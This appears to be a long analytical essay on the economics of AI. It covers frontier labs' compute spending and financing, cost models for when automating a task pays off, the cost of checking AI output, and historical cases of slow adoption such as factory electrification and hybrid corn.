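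The share of spending on final runs may be a poor test anyway, since a company that copies well could save on both experiments and final runs. Absolute spending differs far more. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, compared with $216 million over twelve months at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax. (The MiniMax figure is almost identical to Epoch's nine-month figure in the table above, so one of the periods is probably wrong.) This comparison doesn't adjust for model quality, and some of the gap reflects OpenAI's wider range of research.

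Cheap copying makes a capability more likely to spread once someone has paid to develop it. But it also weakens the incentive to develop it first, because rivals may undercut the original developer before it recovers its costs. Distillers, who train their own models on another model's answers, do pay for those answers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of its revenue comes from distillers, or how much it would lose by blocking them.

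### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

OpenAI plans to spend much more over the rest of the decade, according to leaked projections from a company presentation, which the Financial Times reported and CNA (2026) summarised. The company forecast spending about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030. It expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, meaning that it would pay out that much more than it took in from its business. It projected that revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion, slightly less than the forecast spending on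 computing.

OpenAI prepared the presentation in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company had given investors a spending target of about $600 billion in February, although that may have covered only compute. OpenAI's forecast of negative cash flow shrank from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. The company's spending can rise while its own cash losses fall if partners pay for more of the construction.

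The near-term forecasts have changed even more. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion in cash in 2026. That forecast rose to $17 billion by the third quarter of 2025 and to $25 billion in early 2026, according to leaked figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). On 1 December 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company was on course to burn $45 billion that year and $40 billion in 2027. The report, summarised in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), relied on people familiar with the company's finances, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

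As the figure rose from $25 billion to $45 billion, the forecast for 2027 fell from $57 billion to $40 billion, so the total for the two years rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI seems mainly to be spending the money sooner rather than spending more. This depends on the 2027 forecast being accurate, and most of OpenAI's earlier forecasts were not.

### Whether money or supply runs out first

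OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on computing from larger companies, so their growth also depends on how much those companies can spend. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with the cash from their operations, using quarterly reports from the spring of 2023 to early 2026. Capital spending, on things like data centres and chips, was growing by about 70 per cent a year, and cash from operations by 23 per cent. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash trend from an earlier date could move that point anywhere between the second quarter and the fourth. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash in the second quarter.

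Once the companies cross that line, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Crossing the line does not make a company unprofitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Of the five, Oracle had already crossed the line by early 2026 on Epoch's trends, while Microsoft would not do so until 2028.

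Laboratories can also borrow against future revenue if a financially stronger company guarantees the debt. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of loans financing a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and is repaid last.

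Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 per cent interest, and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5 per cent. Holders of the guaranteed debt also have the right to be repaid first, so Broadcom's guarantee accounts for only part of the 2.75 percentage point difference. Google gave similar support to about $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier laboratories. The Anthropic deals support this for Anthropic, but they also show that lenders wanted Broadcom or Google to back most of the borrowing. These suppliers are using their own credit to help a customer buy from them, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt both sides at once. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with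 it.

Until the autumn of 2026, the shortage of computing power was easier to see than any shortage of money. In its filing, Anthropic said it was constantly short of computing power for its customers. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments in the third quarter, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. These commitments were the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The premium suggests that Anthropic could not simply order more chips.

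Memory is one reason that chips are expensive and hard to supply. Epoch estimates that the fast memory beside an AI processor made up 63 per cent of the cost of a chip's components in 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre, but it limits construction because the servers can't run without it. A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs around $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Developers who already have a grid connection and permits can therefore raise money for a site that would otherwise be ordinary land.

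More money cannot quickly remove these limits. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a much faster rise in chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

### Unsold servers and falling rents

The shortage seemed to ease in November 2026. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information, describes suppliers cutting prices to clear unsold servers. An executive at a company that runs AI models for others said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Another company's chief executive had just signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20 per cent below the October average. At a trading event for computing contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

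Short-term prices fell less. The hourly rent of Nvidia's B200 chip dropped by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, according to the price tracker Ornn, and the research firm SemiAnalysis saw a small recovery afterwards. Finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that the same chip's rent had fallen by 31 per cent in three weeks that June. It then recovered, and by October it was 120 per cent higher than in January, according to Ornn data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If that is right, a further fall of 8.8 per cent would still leave it at about twice its January level.

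Other price data show a much smaller rise, however. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports figures from Silicon Data that put the B200 at just under $5 an hour in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August. Most computing is sold under private contracts, so each tracker covers only part of the market. The fall in multi-year rents would matter more than the hourly price, but the report of the largest drop comes from one unnamed executive.

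The fall in rents could mean that the supply of new chips has caught up with demand, or that some would-be buyers can no longer borrow. There are signs of borrowing trouble among smaller companies that rent out chips. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a pessimistic account of the market, says that bonds issued by one such company, CoreWeave, yield about 18 per cent, and that Nvidia has reduced its commitments to these companies from $36 billion to $32 billion. OpenAI had raised only about $15 billion of a planned $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026), though it held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

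Anthropic had no such trouble. In mid-November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Waters puts their price at almost $92 on 27 November. Chips and power therefore seem to have limited the strongest laboratories more than money did, at least until September, while weaker companies were running short of money by November.

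### What revenue would have to do

Anthropic has committed to buy and lease about $895 billion of computing, and it expects about $447.5 billion of this to fall due before December 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It spent 58 per cent of that revenue on compute and came close to breaking even. At the same ratio, it would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year to cover the payments due before December 2030.

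Anthropic's revenue could reach $180 billion within a couple of years if its recent growth continued, but that growth has slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth fell from nearly 150 per cent to about 45 per cent. The article leaves open whether this was a pause or whether demand for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is approaching saturation.

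OpenAI needs its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That averages about $26 billion a quarter, twice the revenue it expected in the last quarter of 2026. To reach $350 billion in 2030, it would then have to grow by almost 50 per cent a year for three more years. Unless the large cloud companies' cash from operations starts growing about three times as fast, they will have to slow their spending or depend more and more on outside investors.

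AI laboratories also have less freedom to cancel their computing contracts than many of their customers have to stop buying. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had to pay about 80 per cent of its computing commitments at the time whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some contracts are more flexible, including one with SpaceX that Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. Some customers have already reached their spending limits. Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget by April, after about 5,000 of its engineers started using Claude Code, and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

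## When it pays to give a task to AI

A company that caps its AI spending, as Uber reportedly did, has to choose which tasks are worth the money. A task is worth giving to AI only if the system can do it and costs less than paying a person. Most well-known figures about AI and jobs measure only exposure, meaning which work tasks AI could affect in principle, regardless of cost.

### What exposure scores leave out

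Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced some of the most widely quoted scores in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. They estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 per cent at least half, according to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. These estimates leave out what the software would cost and who would buy it, so they are not forecasts.

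Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built a more detailed score. They split 19,281 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations into about 99,000 smaller pieces, and had language models from three companies rate each piece. The models judged how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the piece alone to a professional standard, and whether a person kept an advantage, for example because the work needs physical presence or legal authority. The score for a whole task is

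exposure = (A + B + (100 − C)) ÷ 3

where A is the percentage of time saved, B the percentage AI could complete alone, and C the percentage on which people keep an advantage. A task with A = 60, B = 40 and C = 50 scores 50. The models had to consider economic and legal constraints when they rated A and B, but nobody priced a system for any task. Dominski and colleagues themselves describe exposure as a measure of capability and not of adoption.

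They also compared the scores with employment. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose workers overall compared with other occupations. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 per cent for every 12 points of extra exposure, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused this.

A task can be exposed to automation in one country and not in another. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in 124 economies. A task counted as exposed if existing technology, including machines and software that use no AI, could credibly take over a meaningful share of the work under local conditions. In low-income countries, 43 per cent of the classifications changed from exposed to unexposed when they were based on local instead of American conditions, compared with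 7 per cent in high-income countries. Missing machinery, digital records and internet connections seem to explain part of the difference. This measure is closer to viability than most because it takes economic credibility into account, but it relies on a language model's classifications, whereas a firm would want a cost estimate.

### A vision system against a worker

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues estimated the cost of computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images. They chose it because researchers already knew a good deal about what it costs to build. In their model, a firm automates a task if the task is exposed to computer vision and the system costs less than the labour. They assumed that the system is exactly as accurate as the workers it replaces, so the benefits are equal and only the costs differ.

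The team went through the Labor Department's database by hand and found 420 tasks that a vision system could do, such as inspecting products for damage or reading medical scans. They then recruited people online who knew the jobs, and asked how accurate a worker had to be and what it would cost to collect more examples for training. They got about nine usable answers per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody who knew the work, so they used the average for the other tasks.

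They calculated the cost of a system as

cost = E + D + T + the sum over five years of [(M + D′) ÷ 1.05^y + (R + T′) ÷ (1.05 × 1.22)^y]

where y runs from 0 to 4. E is the engineering work needed to build the system, D is the data, and T is the computing used for training. After that the firm pays every year for maintenance (M), for running the system (R), and for the data and computing to retrain it (D′ and T′), because its accuracy slips as the things it looks at change. Dividing by 1.05 for each year of delay reflects the fact that money due later is worth less today. The 1.22 reflects the team's assumption that computing would get cheaper by about a fifth each year. They discounted the wages and benefits of the workers over the same five years.

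Engineering is the largest fixed cost for many tasks. The team put it at $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or about $2.9 million over five years after discounting. Running the system costs at most $800 a year for each full-time worker it replaces. A firm therefore spends most of the money before the system processes its first image, and the average cost per image falls as the system processes more of them. The average cost of human labour hardly changes with volume. The minimum viable scale is the volume at which the two averages are equal, and below it human labour is cheaper.

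Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery. Bakers spend about 6 per cent of their time checking the quality of ingredients, so for five bakers each earning $48,000 a year, the checking costs 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year in wages. Over five years that comes to about $65,000 after discounting. The engineering alone for an AI system to do the checking would cost more than forty times as much. The bakery would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering, and more to pay for data and training.

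The team found that American firms would gain from automating only 23 per cent of exposed vision work, measured by the pay for it. Vision work accounted for 1.6 per cent of all pay outside farming, so the part worth automating accounted for about 0.4 per cent. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 per cent of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

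The share rises to 88 per cent if a single system does each task for the whole country. But such a system would have to work everywhere, and one that finds broken bones in X-rays may not be able to find cancer in ultrasound images. Firms may also refuse to share the data it needs, and a provider has to win its customers one at a time. Brookings adds that the 88 per cent figure assumes competitive prices. A provider with no rivals could charge more, so fewer firms would gain from buying.

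When the team changed one cost assumption at a time, the share never rose from 23 per cent to more than 33 per cent. Assuming that the system was twice as valuable as the worker raised it to 30 per cent. In a bare-bones case with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached 49 per cent, but even that system would cost about eleven times what the bakery could save. Vision work is scattered in small amounts across many firms, so each halving of costs makes only a limited amount of extra work worth automating.

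The 23 per cent figure is now dated, because it uses cloud prices from 2023 and assumes a model the size of one published in 2014. The engineering costs come from a single project, which forecast how a quantity would change over time and did not involve images. About 40 per cent of the tasks needed more than 95 per cent accuracy, which was beyond the range of the data behind the cost estimates. The sensitivity tests suggest that most custom-built vision systems of that time were too expensive for most firms, but they are much weaker evidence about AI that firms don't have to build.

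### Doing only part of a task

Firms in that model could either replace the worker on a task or leave the task alone. Several of the same researchers removed this restriction in March 2026. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let firms choose how accurate a system to build and keep people for whatever it could not do. Their formula for the total cost can be written as

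total cost = [v × (1 − r) + (1 − v)] × W + K

where W is the cost of doing the whole task by hand, v is the share of the task that is visual, r is the share of the visual work that AI saves, and K is the cost of the AI system.

Suppose that a task costs $100,000 a year by hand and is 80 per cent visual. A system that saves 90 per cent of the visual work leaves $28,000 of labour. If it costs $30,000 a year, the total is $58,000. A system that saves all the visual work leaves $20,000 of labour, but if it costs $60,000 the total rises to $80,000. Both systems beat the worker alone, and the less accurate one is the better buy. (These figures are invented.)

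The last few percentage points cost so much because more data and computing bring smaller and smaller improvements. Li and colleagues measured this by training a vision model in 80 configurations, 50 times each, and fitting a curve to the results. For a task with two categories, such as damaged and undamaged, the curve implies that a small system would save 80 per cent of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger raises this to 91 per cent. For a task with 500 categories, the same increase raises the saving from 35 to 75 per cent.

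To apply the curve to real jobs, the team surveyed 3,778 people in late 2023 about how often workers made mistakes on each task. The respondents were adults on an online survey panel who had at least two years of work experience and said they knew the occupation, though the team calls them domain experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many visual decisions each task involved and how much of the task was visual, and five researchers checked its answers.

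If each firm built its own AI vision systems, they would profitably replace 10.8 per cent of the labour cost that such systems could replace in principle, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99 per cent of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. If one system served each task across the whole economy, the profitable share of that labour cost would rise to 99.6 per cent, which is still less than 4 per cent of all American pay.

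The share of an occupation's work that vision AI could profitably take over depends heavily on how many categories the system must distinguish. With systems shared across an industry group, the share is about 24 per cent for airport security screeners, almost all of it through full automation, because most of their decisions involve a handful of categories. For zoologists, whose work can include choosing between more than 250 species to identify an animal, it is about 6 per cent, all through partial automation.

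Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this for single firms but not for shared systems. In the economy-wide case, full automation makes up 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. Their model implies that if AI services spread widely, people would do little of the visual work and mostly keep the parts of each task that need hands, ears or judgement.

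The 11 per cent figure and the earlier 23 per cent were calculated differently, so the drop is not evidence that automation became less worthwhile between 2024 and 2026. Svanberg and colleagues counted all the pay for a task whenever full automation was worthwhile, whereas Li and colleagues counted only the labour that AI would save within the visual part of each task. Li and colleagues also used newer wage data and a different method of estimating system costs. They allowed for partial automation too, but if costs had stayed the same, that option could only have increased the number of tasks for which firms used AI.

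### How the 23 per cent entered an economic forecast

The 23 per cent became influential through a forecast about the whole economy. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, started from a standard result called Hulten's theorem. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy that those tasks make up, multiplied by the average saving on them. For AI, this becomes

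productivity gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average saving

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the inputs to the estimate in the working paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* as about 20 per cent, 23 per cent and 27 per cent. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 per cent of tasks, and a 27 per cent saving on those would be worth about 1.2 per cent. But the 27 per cent is a saving on labour, which makes up only a little more than half of the cost, so the final figure is about half as large. The working paper's abstract gives a rise in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes a draft that gave 0.71 per cent.

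Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence on savings came from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no such measure. He told MIT that half a per cent in ten years was better than nothing but disappointing.

The calculation is a multiplication, so doubling the share of tasks worth automating doubles the result. The table shows how the result changes when the 23 per cent is replaced with other figures from Svanberg and colleagues and his other inputs stay the same.

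| Exposed tasks worth automating | Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | Each firm builds its own system | 0.66% |
| 33% | Most favourable change to a single cost | 0.95% |
| 49% | Free data and computing, small engineering team | 1.4% |
| 88% | One system per task for the whole country | 2.5% |
| 100% | Every exposed task is worth automating | 2.9% |

Acemoglu's result therefore depends heavily on applying a number from research on vision to tasks that are mostly about language. He also used it for a different period. Svanberg and colleagues calculated the share of vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time, although MIT describes it as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years. In their simulations, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs halved every year, but the share would still be below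 half in 2042 if costs fell by 10 per cent a year. Using the 23 per cent for a whole decade makes sense only if costs fall slowly or if firms take years to act on savings already available. A slow response is plausible because reorganising a firm takes time and money.

However, the 23 per cent only partly explains why Acemoglu's forecast is small. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise global GDP by 7 per cent over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*. The two forecasts are only loosely comparable, because GDP also grows when firms invest more. But even if every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's method would give less than half of that 7 per cent. To get close to 7 per cent, he would also need to assume more exposed tasks or larger savings on each.

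His method also misses new products and faster scientific research, because it counts only savings on tasks that people already do. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *contra acemoglu on ai*, complains that he claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy while excluding the most important ways AI could affect it. That is a fair objection to using 0.66 per cent as an upper limit, but it does not show how large the missing effects would be.

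### Language models that customers don't have to build

The bakery cannot afford an engineering team to build a vision system, but it could start using a general language model today to write to its suppliers. The model's developer has already paid for the data and training and spreads that cost over millions of customers, so the bakery pays just a subscription or a small charge for each request. The bakery's $65,000, which would pay for a few months of an engineer's time, would cover a very large number of these letters.

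In this respect a language model resembles the vision system that serves a whole country, for which the two studies found 88 and 99.6 per cent of the work worth automating. Svanberg and colleagues expected some of this, noting that language models carry over from one setting to another better than vision models and that firms often have plenty of text already. They still thought that many uses would need customisation, for instance to teach a model about a company's own products, and left the question of how many to later research. So the 23 per cent is probably too low for language tasks, but replacing it with 88 would require knowing what customisation costs.

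*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classified a million requests sent in August 2025 by companies that connect Claude to their own software and pay by the amount of text it reads and writes. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 44 per cent of use, more than any other group, even though they cost over 50 per cent more than sales tasks. This suggests that the price of the model is not the main obstacle, since these companies would then be expected to use it mostly for cheap tasks.

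Programming is expensive because it involves long inputs and outputs. It is popular despite its cost because Claude is good at it and programmers' time is valuable. Appel and colleagues compared tasks within the same broad occupation, allowing for how people worked with the model, and found that a task that cost 1 per cent more was used 0.29 per cent less. On that estimate, a 10 per cent price cut would raise use by only about 3 per cent.

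There are several reasons not to rely much on the 0.29. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and tasks that differ in cost may also differ in ways they could not measure. Their sample covers one supplier's customers, who had already decided that Claude was worth paying for, so tasks for which it was too expensive would hardly appear in the data. They compared the costs of different tasks and did not test what would happen if Anthropic raised its prices and customers could switch to a rival. The cost they measured excludes the cost of staff who connect the model to a company's systems and check its work. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the conclusion that price matters little, although it published the underlying data.

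Preparing the information a model needs can also add to the cost of a task. Appel and colleagues found that when inputs were 10 per cent longer, answers were only about 4 per cent longer, so tasks with longer answers needed disproportionately long inputs. A programmer can give the model existing code, but a manager who wants a sales strategy for an important customer may first have to collect what colleagues know and have never written down. The model's price does not include that work, which may cost far more than the answer.

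### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected current and past prices for running models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The price of reaching the same score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 would cost 1 to 4 cents two years later. They attribute about a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and economic forces such as competition.

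Over the same period, the price of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The newest models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. A company that classifies customer complaints can keep using an old level of capability while its price falls sharply. A company that gives its programmers each new frontier model may pay more every year, even though each old model gets cheaper.

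These falls are much faster than the 20% a year that Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing costs. They would still barely reduce the cost of the bakery's vision system, because most of that cost is engineering. As the model gets cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total, so further price cuts matter less.

Test scores are also a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. If a company can recognise a good answer immediately and try again after a bad one, the average model cost of a finished task is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose that a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, while an expensive one costs 40 cents and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A finished task then costs 50 cents with the cheap model and about 44 cents with the expensive one. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success,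 which is often too optimistic because a model may keep failing for the same reason.

### Checking and redoing the work

In most jobs, somebody has to spend time finding out whether an answer is good. Suppose that an employee checks every document an AI system produces and rewrites the bad ones from scratch. The average cost of a document is then

cost = a + k + (1 − p) × h

where a is the price of the AI's attempt, k is the cost of checking it, p is the share of attempts that are good enough, and h is the cost of having a person write the document. AI saves money only if a + k is less than p × h.

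Suppose an employee on $40 an hour takes 30 minutes to write a document, at a cost of $20. An AI draft costs 50 cents, and the employee writes the document if the draft is not good enough. If checking takes six minutes ($4) and 90 per cent of the drafts are good, the average cost is $0.50 + $4 + 0.1 × $20 = $6.50, about a third of the original. If the subject is harder, so that checking takes 20 minutes ($13.33) and only 60 per cent of the drafts are good, the average cost is $21.83, and the company would do better to let the employee write the document from the start. Making the AI free would save only 50 cents, which would not change the decision.

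Mistakes that the checker misses can cost more than all of this. In the easier case, if the employee fails to notice one bad draft in ten, 1 per cent of all documents go out with a serious mistake. If each mistake costs the company $500, that adds $5 per document, and the average comes to $11.30 (slightly less than $6.50 + $5, because the employee rewrites fewer drafts). At $2,000 per mistake, the average is $26.30, more than the employee's $20. But if the employee working alone would also make a serious mistake in 1 per cent of documents, the employee's average would rise by $20 to $40, and the AI would still be much cheaper. A company therefore needs to know how often its own staff make serious mistakes, which many have never measured.

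Some tasks can take much longer to check than others, even when AI does them equally well. A programmer can run a test in seconds to see whether some kinds of code work, although the test may miss security flaws. A lawyer who wants to know whether a summary of 300 pages leaves out something important may have to read all 300. Easy checking may be another reason that programming dominates the business use of Claude. Appel and colleagues found that in 77 per cent of the requests they studied, users delegated the work to the model instead of collaborating with it, but the requests do not show whether anyone checked the results.

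A company can save on checking by letting AI decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to people. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025, according to Li and colleagues, that this was the best policy for certain classification tasks. Agarwal's team also found that showing people the AI's predictions for the remaining cases added little, because people gave the predictions too little weight and made less effort when the AI seemed confident. This approach saves money only if the system is usually right when it is confident. To check that, a company needs people to review a sample of the confident cases too, and to keep doing so when the supplier changes the model.

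## How long organisations take to change their work

A company that lets AI decide the easy cases and sends the rest to its staff has to reorganise the work around the system. Someone must decide who gets the hard cases, who answers for mistakes and what people do with the time they save. The company may also have to put its records in order and retrain its staff before the system is useful. Economists use the term "complementary investment" for spending on the training, data, redesign and equipment that a technology needs before it pays off. This investment can cost more than the technology itself and take decades, as it did when American factories switched from steam to electricity.

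### Electric motors in steam-age factories

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine in most nineteenth-century factories. Metal shafts about three inches thick ran the length of each floor, just below the ceiling, and leather belts carried their motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even when only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

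Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883. At first, most of them replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change let the mill use cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

Factories could never save much money on power. Energy usually made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of the cost of a product, and everything involved in driving the machines made up less than 10 per cent. Some factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. Even if coal was 3 per cent of total costs, that reduced total costs by at most 0.75 per cent.

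The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own motor and taking the shafts down. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, and move one without stopping the others. Cranes could run overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker, summarising manufacturers' reports, said that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so his figures are probably too high.

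National statistics show a large change, but it came late. Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909 and about 78 per cent in 1929. Output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, began to recover after 1919. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new way of running factories, built around electric power, that saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Wages and management methods were changing in the same years, so electricity probably doesn't explain the whole surge.

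Paul David, the economist who made this history famous, blamed most of the delay on old buildings. He explained, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that replacing "still serviceable manufacturing plants" designed for steam or water power was unprofitable. The owner of a sound old mill had to weigh the gain from a better layout against the cost of a new building, while an owner who was building anyway only had to choose between two designs.

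Devine adds that separate motors were expensive. Each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as it did when one motor drove a group of machines. Most engineers in the 1890s also advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, and some still defended the group system in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old shafts until 1962.

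### Hybrid corn and the pull of profit

Hybrid corn needed far less reorganisation. A farmer could buy a bag of the new seed and plant it in the same field with the same equipment. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how fast it spread by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of corn land under hybrid seed in each state:

share = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

Here t is the year, K is the ceiling at which the share levels off, a sets the starting date and b sets the speed. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 ÷ b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so the switch took a little over four years. In Alabama and Texas b was roughly half that, so the switch took eight or nine years. It also started later there.

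Griliches found that profit explained much of both differences. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region, and they started with the places where they could sell the most seed at the lowest cost. Farmers switched faster where the new seed added more to the value of an acre's crop. Some sociologists objected that familiarity mattered too, because farmers who already grew one hybrid crop were quicker to try another. Griliches thought the two explanations were compatible, and they probably are, since a farmer who has grown one hybrid has a better idea of what another would earn.

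His result is a reason not to treat every slow adopter as irrational. A Texas farmer who waited often had less to gain from adopting, and the same is true of the small bakery that doesn't build a vision system.

Technologies have taken much longer to spread between countries. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was more than a century for steamships and under ten years for the internet, and newer technologies generally arrived faster. The lag runs only to a country's first use of a technology, which may be long before most people there have it. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up on first use but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used each technology once it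 arrived.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a useful technology look like a failure for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in a 2021 paper on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries use and which prompt further inventions in those industries. Statisticians count a machine that a company buys as investment, but when employees spend a year redesigning how the company works, statisticians count their hours and mostly leave out what those hours produced.

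Suppose a company has 100 workers and sells $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of the workers stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. In the third year they go back to their jobs, and the new system lets everyone produce 20 per cent more than before.

| Year | Sales | Value of redesign work, at cost | Measured output per worker | Output per worker including redesign |
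|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10m | – | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9m | $1m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $12m | – | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by a third, which gives the graph its J shape. If the redesign work is counted as output, productivity stays level and then rises by 20 per cent. That 20 per cent still overstates the technology's own contribution, because part of the rise is a return on the $2 million of redesign work.

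Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computers and software. They estimated that by the end of 2017, American productivity was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. They inferred the value of the unmeasured investment from companies' share prices, so if investors overvalue companies, the method counts the excess as investment. The method is therefore hard to use for AI while nobody knows whether AI companies are worth what investors pay.

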